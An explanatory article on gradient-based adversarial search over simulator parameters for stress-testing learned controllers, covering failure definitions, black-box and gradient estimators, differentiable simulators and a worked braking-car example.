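# Gradient-based adversarial search over simulator parameters: how it stress-tests learned controllers, and where it fails

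## Testing a controller in simulation: scenarios, failures and search

Gradient-based adversarial search finds conditions under which a learned controller fails, before engineers deploy it in a car, an aircraft or a robot. A controller, which many robotics papers call a policy, is a function from sensor readings to actions, such as from camera images to steering and braking. When the function is a neural network, nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave on a wet road behind an erratic van. Engineers therefore run it in a simulator and vary the road and the van until something goes wrong. Gradient-based search chooses these variations by computing how the controller's performance changes with each simulated condition, then moving the conditions in the direction that makes performance worse.

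The method belongs to the wider field of safety validation, where most methods don't use gradients. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the problem statement that much of the field shares. They leave out formal verification, which tries to prove a system safe under every possible disturbance, because it often scales badly and they consider networks with millions of weights too large for it. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that shares three authors with the survey, covers search and sampling first, then formal methods and runtime monitoring.

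### The closed loop

A simulated test runs in a loop. At time step t the simulator holds a state xₜ, which records the positions and speeds of everything in the scene. A sensor model R turns that state into an observation oₜ, the controller π turns the observation into an action, and the physics f turn state and action into the next state. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, a framework for predicting and repairing robot failures, describe the loop with two equations:

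oₜ = R(xₜ; φ)

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(oₜ); φ)

The scenario parameters, φ, are the numbers that set up the test, such as road friction, wind, the position of an obstacle and the actions of other drivers. A rollout is one complete run of the loop, and the horizon, T, is the number of time steps in it. If gusts or sensor noise are random, Dawson and colleagues put the random values themselves into φ. The same φ then always produces the same rollout, so an engineer can replay any failure exactly.

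Closed-loop testing matters because a controller's actions affect its later inputs. If a car drifts left at step 10, its camera image at step 11 changes, and a small steering error can grow. Recorded footage cannot expose this, because it stays the same whatever the controller does. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, reruns the whole simulation after every change to the scenario and lets the driving system react, so any scenario it keeps is one that the particular system under test cannot handle.

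Each rollout receives a cost J(φ), which is higher when the controller does worse. The rollout counts as a failure when J(φ) reaches a threshold J*. The cost also depends on the controller's weights, but those stay fixed throughout a stress test, so the tester can change only φ.

A cost function that is 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else defines failure correctly, but it gives every safe rollout the same value, so a search has no guidance until it finds a crash. Testers therefore prefer a margin, a continuous measure of how far the rollout was from failing. For collisions, the usual margin is the smallest distance between the vehicles. Corso and colleagues give an example of a more complicated requirement, in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals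 over time, can express that rule, and a standard calculation converts it into a single number, called robustness, for how close the flight came to breaking it. Corso and colleagues minimise robustness, so J here is robustness with the sign reversed. They also warn that robustness may not be differentiable everywhere, and that a variable with large numerical values can dominate the others.

The last component is the scenario distribution p(φ), the assumed probability of each setting in normal use. Experts can specify it or engineers can fit it to data, though some tests don't need it.

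### A car that brakes late

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead. The controller applies full braking 0.5 s later. The only scenario parameter is the friction coefficient μ between the tyres and the road.

During the half second the car covers 7.5 m. After that it slows at 9.81 × μ metres per second squared, and a car doing 15 m/s needs 225/(2 × 9.81 × μ) metres to stop at that rate. The final gap to the obstacle, in metres, is

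35 − 7.5 − 225/(2 × 9.81 × μ)

The cost J(μ) is the negative of this gap, and the failure threshold J* is zero. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, the car stops about 11.1 m short of the obstacle. The gap falls to zero at μ ≈ 0.417, and below that the car collides. At μ = 0.3 the gap is about −10.7 m, so the car would have needed another 10.7 m of road to stop. It hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s.

Suppose friction in ordinary use is normally distributed with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. The critical value is then 2.83 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a collision is about 0.0023, or one in 430 drives.

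### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the failure rate

People who say that they are "looking for failures" may have any of three tasks in mind, and Corso and colleagues define them separately.

Falsification means finding some φ with J(φ) ≥ J*. For the braking car, either μ = 0.2 or μ = 0.4 is enough. Falsification does not use the scenario distribution, but the tester still has to choose the allowed range of φ.

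Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the φ with the highest p(φ) among all those that fail. Here the answer is a friction just under 0.417, because the density rises towards the mean and the failures closest to the mean lie just below that boundary. Maximising J alone drives the search to the lowest friction allowed, because the cost grows without limit as the road gets more slippery. If the lowest value is μ = 0.1, the search returns a road that turns up about once in a billion draws. The controller does fail there, but few testers would make that failure their first priority. One remedy that Corso and colleagues describe amounts to maximising J(φ) + λp(φ), with the sign changed to suit J. The tester chooses the weight λ to favour plausible conditions.

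Failure-probability estimation aims to calculate the probability of failure itself, here 0.0023. This is the figure that matters for certification, and a list of failures does not provide it. If an adversarial search crashes the car in 500 out of 1,000 rollouts, that does not mean the controller crashes half the time, because the search selects conditions that cause crashes. The list may also represent some kinds of failure much better than others. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) states that common falsification methods "usually cover a limited portion of the failure space".

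The rate also depends on the scenario distribution much more than the other two answers do. Raising the standard deviation of friction from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the collision probability from 0.0023 to about 0.03, a factor of nearly thirteen, without changing the critical friction, the controller or any individual failure.

Estimating a failure rate by plain counting takes many more rollouts than finding a failure. Estimating the 0.0023 to within about 10% (one standard error) takes some 43,000 rollouts. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by p(φ)/q(φ) to correct for the change. If q is a normal distribution centred on 0.417 with the same spread of 0.1, about half the rollouts end in a collision, and roughly 320 rollouts give the same accuracy. But choosing that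 q required knowing where the failures began. Dawson and colleagues point out that importance sampling struggles in high-dimensional search spaces, where failures become sparse and so a good q is hard to find.

### Random search

The simplest way to look for a failure is to draw φ from the scenario distribution, run the rollout, and repeat. Each rollout is an independent trial that fails with some probability p. All N of them pass with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

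1 − (1−p)ᴺ

For the braking car, 100 rollouts have a 21% chance of including at least one collision. The chance rises to only 63% with 430 rollouts, which contain one collision on average, and reaching 95% takes about 1,300. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/p rollouts, where p is the probability of failure per rollout, so a controller that fails once in a million drives needs about three million. That many might be practical when the simulator is a one-line formula, but not when it renders camera images at every step.

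Random search can run in parallel on as many machines as are available, and its rollouts also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, p. The expected number of rollouts needed to find a failure depends only on p, not on the number of scenario parameters. However, random search doesn't use earlier results to choose new scenarios. If a vehicle stops 20 cm short of an obstacle, a slightly more slippery road is probably worth testing, but the next scenario is still drawn at random.

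### Searches that learn from the cost

Black-box search uses the cost of each rollout to choose which parameters to try next. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, so it works with almost any simulator. Three families of methods account for much of current practice.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the costs observed so far. The model predicts J at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm picks the next φ by weighing high predicted cost against high uncertainty, runs that one rollout, and refits the model. This suits simulators that need a lot of compute per run, because the effort goes into choosing each run well. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used such a model for all three of the goals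 above, with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Gaussian processes handle large numbers of parameters or data points poorly, though various workarounds split the space into regions or project it onto fewer dimensions.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) maintains a Gaussian distribution over φ. In each generation it draws a batch of settings, runs them, and ranks them by cost. The Gaussian then shifts its centre towards the best-ranked settings and stretches along the directions in which they lie. In the braking-car example, the slipperiest few draws in each batch rank best, so the centre moves down from 0.7, and after some generations most runs end in a collision. The method uses only the ranking, so it tolerates badly scaled or jagged costs. However, it has to learn a full covariance matrix, which has 80,200 separate entries for 400 parameters.

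With reinforcement learning, the adversary is itself a trained controller. At each time step it observes the simulation and chooses a disturbance, such as how hard the car in front should brake, and it is rewarded during training when the system under test fails. Adaptive stress testing, a well-known version, adds the log-probability of each disturbance to the reward, which steers the adversary towards likely failures. Because the adversary learns how to react instead of learning one fixed sequence of disturbances, it can handle long horizons and random environments. However, according to Corso and colleagues, training may need many rollouts and can be brittle.

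*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for controlling an adversarial car that drives ahead of several others and has to cause a crash among them without crashing itself. The other cars use adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-changing rule, so the study tests hand-written controllers, not learned ones. One method is soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to its most successful draws, much as CMA-ES does. In a single-lane platoon, the cross-entropy method found about 528 failures per 1,000 samples and soft actor-critic found about 104. On a multi-lane highway, soft actor-critic found more, with 155 against 118.

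This reversal favours the learned adversary less than it appears to, because each of its highway simulations took 7.2 seconds, against 2.2 for the cross-entropy method. On those figures, the cross-entropy method still found about two and a half times as many failures per second. Chang and colleagues also report that the learned adversary drove more like an ordinary car, but the scores varied so much between the four repetitions that the difference could easily be noise. Their observation that the learned adversary worked without a hand-written template of manoeuvres, which the cross-entropy search relied on, does seem to hold. That could matter a good deal where nobody knows which manoeuvres are dangerous.

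*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools and a random baseline in an annual competition for falsification tools, normally with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The AT1 requirement is that a car with automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds, while the adversary controls the throttle and brake. The NN requirement is that a levitating magnet positioned by a neural network must settle near its target after every change of target. The mean simulation counts below cover only successful trials, with inputs restricted to piecewise-constant signals.

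| Search | AT1: trials with a failure | AT1: mean simulations | NN: trials with a failure | NN: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 277 |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 of 10 | 1,132 | 10 of 10 | 76 |
| CMA-ES with tree search (ForeSee) | 8 of 10 | 473 | 10 of 10 | 127 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10 | 31 | no result | no result |
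| Language model proposing inputs (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 158 |

The budgets were unequal: the Bayesian tool had to spread its 1,500 simulations over all ten transmission requirements, while the reinforcement-learning tool stopped at 100. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and the results in the table support that decision. On the neural-network controller, the only learned system of the two, random search succeeded in every trial. It needed 277 simulations on average, against 76 for the quickest search in the table and 53 for ATheNA, a competing tool that adds a hand-written cost function for each requirement. On AT1, one of the transmission requirements, random search failed in all ten trials, although holding the throttle open and staying off the brake is enough to cause a violation. GLLMPro, which gives GPT-5 the requirement and the signal names, found a violation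 with its first proposal in every trial.

### One parameter and four hundred

Random search misses such an obvious failure on AT1 because several input values have to be extreme together. The inputs in that benchmark can change every five seconds, so the first 20 seconds contain four throttle values and four brake values. If, as an illustration, a failure required each of the eight to fall in the most dangerous fifth of its range, about 2.6 random draws in a million would produce one. Ten trials of 1,500 draws each would then together find no failures about 96% of the time.

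The braking car avoids this difficulty because its cost is monotonic in friction. Less friction always means a longer stop. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* makes the same point about speed: a single critical value separates the safe tests from the crashes, so speeds below it need no further testing. A tester who knows this can bisect the friction range from 0.1 to 1 and locate the critical value to within 0.001 in ten rollouts. Even a tester who didn't know the cost was monotonic could map the whole curve with a hundred evenly spaced rollouts, about 35 of which would end in a collision. Random search would also need only a few draws to find a collision if it sampled that range evenly instead of drawing from the scenario distribution.

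Realistic scenarios have many more parameters. In KING, the parameters are the steering and acceleration of each adversarial vehicle at each time step, so a scenario with N vehicles and a horizon of T steps has N × T × 2 of them. Two vehicles over 100 steps have 400 parameters, and a grid with just two values for each would need around 10¹²⁰ rollouts. Corso and colleagues list the exponential growth of the search space with the horizon as the biggest drawback of optimising over whole sequences of disturbances.

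Having many parameters does not by itself make failures rare. If half of all traffic patterns crash the car, random search will find a crash by the second or third try, whether φ has four entries or four hundred. Sometimes only a few parameters matter, and a search that identifies them can ignore the rest. Search is hard when a failure requires many parameters to shift slightly in a coordinated way, which is the kind of failure to expect from a well-trained controller.

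In that case, a black-box search has trouble choosing a direction. With one parameter, a single extra rollout shows whether raising or lowering it is worse for the controller. With 400, a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the cost J rises fastest. The typical overlap between the two is one over the square root of the number of parameters, so a random step changes J by about a twentieth as much as a step of the same length in the best direction, and half of the time it lowers J. CMA-ES and its relatives improve on random steps by pooling the results of many rollouts, but they still need those simulations to find a good direction. The gradient of J with respect to φ consists of all 400 slopes and points in the steepest direction, so a search that can obtain it accurately and with little computation avoids most of those simulations.

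## How the gradient of a simulation run is computed or estimated

For the braking car, calculus gives the gradient in one line. The gap to the obstacle is 35 − 7.5 − 225/(2 × 9.81 × μ), so it grows with friction at a rate of

225/(2 × 9.81 × μ²)

At μ = 0.7, the gap changes by about 23.4 m per unit of friction. J is the negative of the gap, so its slope is −23.4. To raise J, the adversary should lower the friction, and each reduction of 0.01 shrinks the gap by about 23 cm.

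Most simulators have no such formula, because they reach the final state by repeating a small calculation hundreds of times. A first-order, or pathwise, gradient comes from differentiating that calculation step by step. A zeroth-order gradient comes from running the simulator at several slightly different settings and comparing the costs, so it needs no derivatives.

### The chain rule over time steps

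A change in φ affects the state at step t+1 in two ways. It enters the calculation of that step, and it has already altered the state from which the step starts. Write Sₜ for the sensitivity dxₜ/dφ, a table with one row for each of the n state variables and one column for each of the p scenario parameters. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = AₜSₜ + Bₜ

Here Aₜ is the derivative of the next state with respect to the present one, and Bₜ is its derivative with respect to φ within the step. Both include the controller's reaction. S₀ is zero unless φ sets the starting state, as the position of a parked van would. The gradient of the cost adds up the contributions of all the states:

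dJ/dφ = Σₜ (∂J/∂xₜ)Sₜ

If φ also appears in the cost formula itself, the sum needs one more term, ∂J/∂φ.

In a simulation of the braking car, each step of length Δt reduces the speed by 9.81 × μ × Δt and moves the car forward by its speed times Δt. After r seconds of braking, the derivative of speed with respect to friction is −9.81r, and the derivative of position is −9.81r²/2. The car stops after 2.18 s, when the derivative of its position is −23.4 m per unit of friction, which matches the formula. More friction also makes the car stop sooner, but the car is hardly moving by then, so the change in timing has no first-order effect on where it stops.

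This procedure is called forward accumulation. It updates the whole n × p table as the simulation runs, so it needs no record of earlier steps, but the computation grows with the number of parameters. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, puts the computation on the order of p simulations. For the two-vehicle traffic scenario with 400 parameters, one gradient would therefore take about as much computation as 400 rollouts.

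### Working backwards from the cost

Reverse accumulation starts at the end of the rollout. Let λₜ be the derivative of J with respect to the state at step t, counting everything that happens afterwards. At the last step λ is simply ∂J/∂x, and the earlier values follow from

λₜ = Aₜᵀλₜ₊₁ + (∂J/∂xₜ)ᵀ

dJ/dφ = Σₜ Bₜᵀλₜ₊₁

If φ sets the starting state, the gradient also includes the term S₀ᵀλ₀. The vector λₜ has n entries regardless of the number of parameters p, so the gradient takes as much computation as a few simulations, whether p is 1 or 400.

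In the braking example, an extra 1 m/s with r seconds of braking left would carry the car about r metres further, so the speed entry of λ is r. One unit of friction reduces the speed at that step by 9.81 × Δt and therefore contributes −9.81 × r × Δt to the slope of J. These contributions sum to −23.4 over the whole stop. If friction could differ in every hundredth of a second, there would be about 218 parameters, and each contribution would be the slope for one of them. These slopes run from −0.21 at the start of braking to almost zero just before the stop, so a patch of ice adds the most distance where the car first brakes. Forward accumulation would need 218 columns to compute the same slopes.

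Automatic differentiation, available in libraries such as JAX and PyTorch, removes the need to derive Aₜ and Bₜ by hand for a large simulator. It splits a program into elementary operations with known derivatives and applies the chain rule to them. Dawson and colleagues report that a rollout with reverse-mode differentiation took between 1.1 and 4.7 times as long as one without it. Their largest set of scenario parameters was a wind field of 1,280 numbers acting on a formation of drones. With five drones, differentiation raised the average rollout time from 0.033 to 0.054 seconds. The timings varied a lot between trials, but differentiation was still much faster than perturbing the 1,280 numbers one at a time, which would take 1,281 rollouts, or about 42 seconds.

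Reverse accumulation needs a lot of memory because Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the state at step t, and the backward pass uses them in reverse order after the simulation has finished. If the images and network activations from one time step take up 100 MB, those from a 400-step rollout take up 40 GB.

Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing selected states and recomputing the rest. In a driving scene, the state is only a few numbers per vehicle, so the program can keep all 400 states and redo the rendering and network evaluation one step at a time during the backward pass. This cuts peak memory to little more than 100 MB and adds roughly the computation of one more rollout. Cloth and fluids have large states, so the program might keep only every 100th state of a 10,000-step run and simulate each stretch again when the backward pass reaches it. It then never holds more than about 200 states. The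 repeated stretch has to match the original, but as Shu and colleagues point out, parallel hardware that adds numbers in a varying order can produce a slightly different trajectory the second time.

Running the physics backwards from the final state would avoid most of the storage, but damping makes this unstable. If each forward step shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size, each reversed step enlarges it by a factor of 1/0.9, so 100 reversed steps enlarge a rounding error almost 38,000-fold.

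### The direct path and the indirect path

With uₜ for the controller's action, Aₜ and Bₜ separate into physics and reaction:

Aₜ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂x)

Bₜ = ∂f/∂φ + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂φ)

The direct path is the influence of φ on the cost through the physics alone (∂f/∂φ and ∂f/∂x). The indirect path is the influence that passes at least once through the sensor model R and the controller π.

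Friction affects the original braking car's gap only through the direct path, because its controller brakes at the same moment on every road. A different controller might detect slippery roads and approach 1 m/s more slowly for every 0.1 that friction drops, starting from 15 m/s at μ = 0.7. The direct path still adds 23.4 m of gap per unit of friction. But the car now also approaches faster when grip is better, and each extra 1 m/s shortens the gap by 2.7 m, so the indirect path subtracts 26.8 m. The total is −3.4 m per unit of friction, so a slightly more slippery road makes this car slightly safer. The gap is 11.35 m at μ = 0.6 and 11.12 m at μ = 0.7. An adversary that followed only the direct path would lower the friction and, at first, make the test easier.

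A search can still succeed without the indirect path. Dawson and colleagues note that KING found failures while skipping the rendering step in the backward pass. The shortcut depends on the gradient through the direct path pointing in roughly the right direction.

Some parameters have no direct effect on the simulated dynamics. Dimming the lights in a simulated street, for example, does not directly change the grip of the tyres or the motion of any vehicle, so ∂f/∂φ is zero. Lighting can influence the cost only through (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂φ), because it changes the image, the controller reacts to the image, and the reaction changes the motion. A first-order gradient for lighting therefore requires both a differentiable renderer and a differentiable controller. Dawson and colleagues' published formula for dxₜ₊₁/dφ has no ∂R/∂φ term, so it would give exactly zero for a lighting parameter. In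 practice, they compute the gradient by automatic differentiation of the full program, which includes the term wherever the renderer's code uses φ.

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) differentiates through such a chain for an aircraft taxiing on a runway, using images from the X-Plane flight simulator. A perception network and a planning network turn an image from a wing-mounted camera into waypoints. A model-predictive controller, which chooses actions by solving an optimisation problem over the next several time steps, then tracks the waypoints with a control cost J. The scenario parameters are a short list of numbers that a decoder, another neural network, turns into an image. Every part is differentiable, including the optimisation problem, so the gradient of J can be computed back through the controller, the two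 networks and the decoder to the scenario parameters.

Agarwal and Chinchali's adversary maximises J minus a weighted penalty on the squared distance between the original and altered numbers. The penalty keeps the altered image plausible. On the runway images, the adversary learned to blur the centre-line, much as fog would. The waypoints became less accurate and J rose, although the aircraft's physics had not changed.

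The method covers less than a closed-loop test, because the gradient passes through only one image and one planned trajectory, and the aircraft's actions don't change what the camera sees next. It is also limited to images the decoder can generate, and Agarwal and Chinchali had to train theirs on night images before it could produce any. Their main result is that, after retraining on the adversarial images, the perception and planning networks had a 36.2% lower control cost on night images than networks trained with ordinary image augmentation. This is good evidence that the adversarial images were useful for training, but only indirect evidence of how well the gradient finds failures.

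### Three things a simulator can differentiate

For stiff materials and contact, many simulators define the next state as the solution of an equation, g(xₜ₊₁; xₜ, φ) = 0, instead of evaluating an explicit formula f, as above. They run an iterative solver that stops after a fixed number of passes or at some tolerance. Shu and colleagues distinguish three things that "the gradient of the simulator" can then mean.

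A simulator can compute the gradient of a run by differentiating through every pass of its solver. The result is the exact derivative of the program's output, whether or not the solver converged, as long as a small change in the simulator parameters φ doesn't change which branch the program takes. Storing all the passes multiplies memory use by the number of passes.

It can return the derivative of the equation it was solving. The implicit function theorem gives this without reference to the solver's passes:

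∂xₜ₊₁/∂φ = −(∂g/∂xₜ₊₁)⁻¹ (∂g/∂φ)

The formula assumes that xₜ₊₁ solves the equation exactly. Suppose a solver looks for y = 0.5y + φ by starting at y = 0 and repeatedly replacing y with 0.5y + φ. The true solution is 2φ, but after three passes the solver has reached 1.75φ. A simulator that stopped there and used the implicit function theorem would compute a slope of 2 with respect to φ, although the slope of its output is 1.75. Shu and colleagues measured far larger mismatches for stiff materials.

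Alternatively, a gradient method can return the derivative of the continuous equations of motion, before time is divided into steps. For the braking car, this differs slightly from the derivative of the stepped simulation, though each is correct for its own model. A simulator that moves the car in steps of 0.1 s, using the speed at the start of each step, produces a final gap whose slope at μ = 0.7 is 22.7 m per unit of friction, while the continuous equations give 23.4.

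Dawson and colleagues advise using the implicit function theorem because, they say, differentiating through the solver's passes usually gives poor gradients. That seems right when the solver converges tightly. When it stops early, there is a reason to prefer the derivative of the computation that ran for stress testing, because that computation determines whether the rollout counts as a failure. A finite-difference check of the simulator at its normal settings also tests this derivative directly.

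### Which engines return which derivative

An engine's documentation often describes how it computes derivatives but doesn't make clear what it is differentiating. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists around fifty engines published before 2024. Most of them, including the 2018 rigid-body engine of de Avila Belbute-Peres and colleagues, rely on automatic differentiation. Shu and colleagues group that engine with those that differentiate the equation satisfied at convergence, because it applies implicit differentiation to its contact solver and automatic differentiation to everything else. Both descriptions are accurate, but a tester needs the second to know what to expect when the solver stops before converging.

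The table follows the classification of Shu and colleagues.

| Engine | What it simulates | Derivative it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Brax | Rigid bodies, in thousands of parallel copies | The computation it ran |
| DiffTaichi | Rigid and soft bodies, liquids | The computation it ran |
| DiffMJX | Rigid bodies with contact | The computation it ran, with an option to substitute modified contact derivatives |
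| ΦFlow | Fluids | The computation it ran, except that it treats the pressure solve as exact |
| Nimble | Rigid bodies with hard contact | The contact equation it was solving, with optional heuristic directions |
| DiffPD | Soft bodies | The equation it was solving |
| Dojo | Rigid bodies with hard contact | A version of the equation with softer contact than the simulation used |
| Real2Sim | Viscoelastic solids | The continuous dynamics |

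Two newer engines, Genesis and Newton, each combine several kinds of physics, and the derivative may depend on which solver the user selects. Both use a compiler to generate derivative code, but only for part of their physics. In Genesis, that part is a particle-and-grid method for deformable materials. In Newton, the MuJoCo Warp solver isn't differentiable.

A physics engine also covers only f. Testing a camera-based controller requires a differentiable R too, and when Dawson and colleagues built RADIUM, they found no readily available environment that combined the two. They wrote their own simulator and a basic renderer in JAX instead of using CARLA, an established driving simulator.

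### Finite differences

A tester without a differentiable simulator can still measure slopes. The central difference for one parameter uses two rollouts:

dJ/dφ ≈ [J(φ + h) − J(φ − h)]/(2h)

For the braking car with h = 0.01, the gap is 11.348 m at μ = 0.71 and 10.880 m at μ = 0.69. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of 23.41, and the exact slope is 23.40. A one-sided difference between μ = 0.70 and μ = 0.71 gives 23.07, which is 1.4% too low.

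The choice of step h trades off two errors. The formula's own error scales as h², while the rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal costs scales as 1/h. For a smooth, well-scaled cost, the best h leaves an error of order ε^(2/3), where ε is the relative precision of the arithmetic. That error is about 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 10⁻¹¹ in double.

Randomness causes much larger errors than rounding. If every rollout draws new wind gusts that move the final gap by 0.1 m, a central difference with h = 0.01 has a standard error of about 7 m per unit of friction. Putting the random values into φ and holding them fixed, as RADIUM does, removes this error.

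With p parameters, central differences take 2p rollouts and one-sided differences take p + 1. Finite differences are often the sensible choice when there are only a few parameters. Shu and colleagues mention PhysAvatar, which fits a garment's density, stretching stiffness and bending stiffness to video. Its cloth simulator had no analytic gradient, so it estimates the gradient for those three parameters by finite differences.

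### Gaussian smoothing

Another zeroth-order method perturbs all the parameters at once. It replaces J with its average over Gaussian noise:

J_σ(φ) = E[J(φ + σε)]

Here ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Write z for the perturbed parameters φ + σε and p(z; φ) for their density. The average is ∫ J(z) p(z; φ) dz, in which φ appears only in the density. Differentiating therefore leaves J alone:

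∇J_σ = ∫ J(z) ∇p(z; φ) dz = E[J(z) ∇log p(z; φ)]

The derivative of the log-density is called the score, which gives the score-function estimator its name. For Gaussian noise the score is ε/σ, so

∇J_σ = E[J(φ + σε) ε]/σ

The tester draws N perturbations of the simulator parameters, runs a rollout for each, multiplies each perturbation by the cost of its rollout, and averages the results. Perturbations that raise the cost get more weight than those that lower it, so the average points towards higher cost.

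In this form the estimate is extremely noisy. If J were 100 everywhere, the true gradient would be zero, yet every sample would be 100ε/σ, and only averaging over many samples would cancel them. The remedy is a baseline, a constant b that the tester subtracts from every cost. Because ε has mean zero, this leaves the average unchanged:

∇J_σ = E[(J(φ + σε) − b) ε]/σ

A natural choice for b is the cost of the unperturbed rollout. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) uses the corresponding baseline to train controllers, where the gradient is with respect to the network's weights, the noise enters through the actions at each time step, and the objective is to maximise a reward. The derivation also applies to stress-testing because it does not depend on what the parameters represent.

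For the braking car with σ = 0.02, estimating the slope to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 200 rollouts with this baseline and about 57,000 without it.

### Cost and noise as parameters multiply

The baseline does not remove the noise from perturbing many parameters together. Suppose J is close to linear over the range of the perturbations, with gradient g. Each sample is then (g·ε)ε, which has mean g and total variance (p + 1)|g|². Reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient's length therefore takes about 100 × (p + 1) rollouts. The table compares the methods in units of one plain rollout, using Dawson and colleagues' timings for reverse accumulation.

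| Method | 1 parameter | 400 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse accumulation | 1.1 to 4.7 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| Forward accumulation | order of 1 | order of 400 |
| Central differences | 2 | 800 |
| Gaussian smoothing with baseline, 10% error | about 200 | about 40,000 |

Gaussian smoothing is a poor way to get an accurate gradient of a smooth cost, but a search may not need an accurate one. Under the same linear assumption, smoothing with 40 rollouts over 400 parameters gives a direction whose overlap with the true gradient is about 0.3, compared with a typical overlap of 0.05 for a random direction. Central differences with 40 rollouts would cover only 20 of the 400 parameters.

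Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, attribute part of the noise to the score-function estimator's use of only the total cost. In a traffic scenario, fluctuations caused by perturbing one vehicle's braking would add noise to the estimated slope for another vehicle's steering, even if the two never interact. When the cost is a sum of D such separate terms, the variance can grow as D². A first-order gradient includes only the paths through which a parameter affects the cost. The variance of its average over Gaussian perturbations has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters but does depend on how steep the cost can get, so the first-order gradient can be the noisier of the two when the cost varies sharply. The braking cost changes gently around μ = 0.7, where a single differentiated rollout at a randomly perturbed friction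 has a standard error of about 1.3 m per unit, lower than the score-function estimator achieves with 200 rollouts.

### When each estimate is correct on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the quantity being estimated. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) splits the expected squared error into the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging more rollouts reduces the variance but not the bias.

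Reverse and forward accumulation give the exact derivative at a fixed φ, up to rounding, provided that J is differentiable there and the simulator differentiates the computation it ran. Finite differences have a small bias that vanishes as h shrinks. The score-function method instead estimates the slope of the smoothed cost J_σ, which differs from the slope of J wherever the cost is curved. For the braking car, the smoothed slope is steeper by about 0.2% at σ = 0.02 and about 7% at σ = 0.1.

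The tester can also estimate the slope of J_σ from first-order gradients, by averaging ∇J(φ + σε) over random perturbations ε. This estimate is unbiased when the derivative of the average equals the average of the derivative, which holds if J is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and of bounded steepness. It can fail when J jumps. For example, if J is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, every rollout has a derivative of zero even though the probability of a crash changes with φ. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that discontinuities and stiffness can undermine first-order estimates in controller training, and proposes mixing these estimates with zeroth-order ones.

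The score-function estimator works even when J has jumps, because it doesn't use the derivative of J. It does require that the noise density vary smoothly with φ and that the set of values the noise can produce not depend on φ. Mohamed and colleagues give an example that breaks the second condition. If x is uniform between 0 and θ, its mean is θ/2, so the slope of the mean with respect to θ is ½, but the score-function estimator returns −½. Drawing perturbations uniformly from a box centred on φ breaks the same condition, because the box moves with φ.

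The averages must also be finite, and strictly speaking the braking car fails this condition. Gaussian noise can produce a friction arbitrarily close to zero, where the stopping distance grows without bound, so J_σ does not exist. With σ = 0.02, such a draw is about 35 standard deviations from the mean and will never occur in practice. Setting a lower limit on friction, such as 0.1, makes the average finite.

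## Climbing the gradient to a failure, with evidence from driving simulators

A tester who can compute the gradient of J can look for a failure by changing the scenario parameters in small steps, each in the direction in which J rises fastest. This method is called projected gradient ascent, and its basic version goes as follows:

1. Choose starting values for φ, such as those of an ordinary drive.
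2. Run a rollout and calculate J(φ). If J(φ) ≥ J*, record the failure and stop.
3. Compute the gradient ∇J(φ), usually by reverse accumulation.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to φ.
5. If the new φ lies outside the allowed values, replace it with the nearest allowed value.
6. Return to step 2. When J stops rising or the budget for this attempt runs out, start again from a different φ.

Steps 4 and 5 together are

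φ ← Π(φ + α∇J(φ))

where α sets the step size and Π, the projection, finds the nearest allowed value.

For the braking car, suppose the search starts at μ = 0.7 and lowers the friction by 0.1 at a time. The final gap shrinks from 11.1 m to 8.4 m at μ = 0.6 and 4.6 m at μ = 0.5. At μ = 0.4 the car would need another 1.2 m of road to stop, so it collides after three steps and four rollouts. Random draws from the scenario distribution take 430 rollouts on average to find a collision. The collision found by the search is one of the more plausible ones, because the search began on a typical road and stopped at the first failure.

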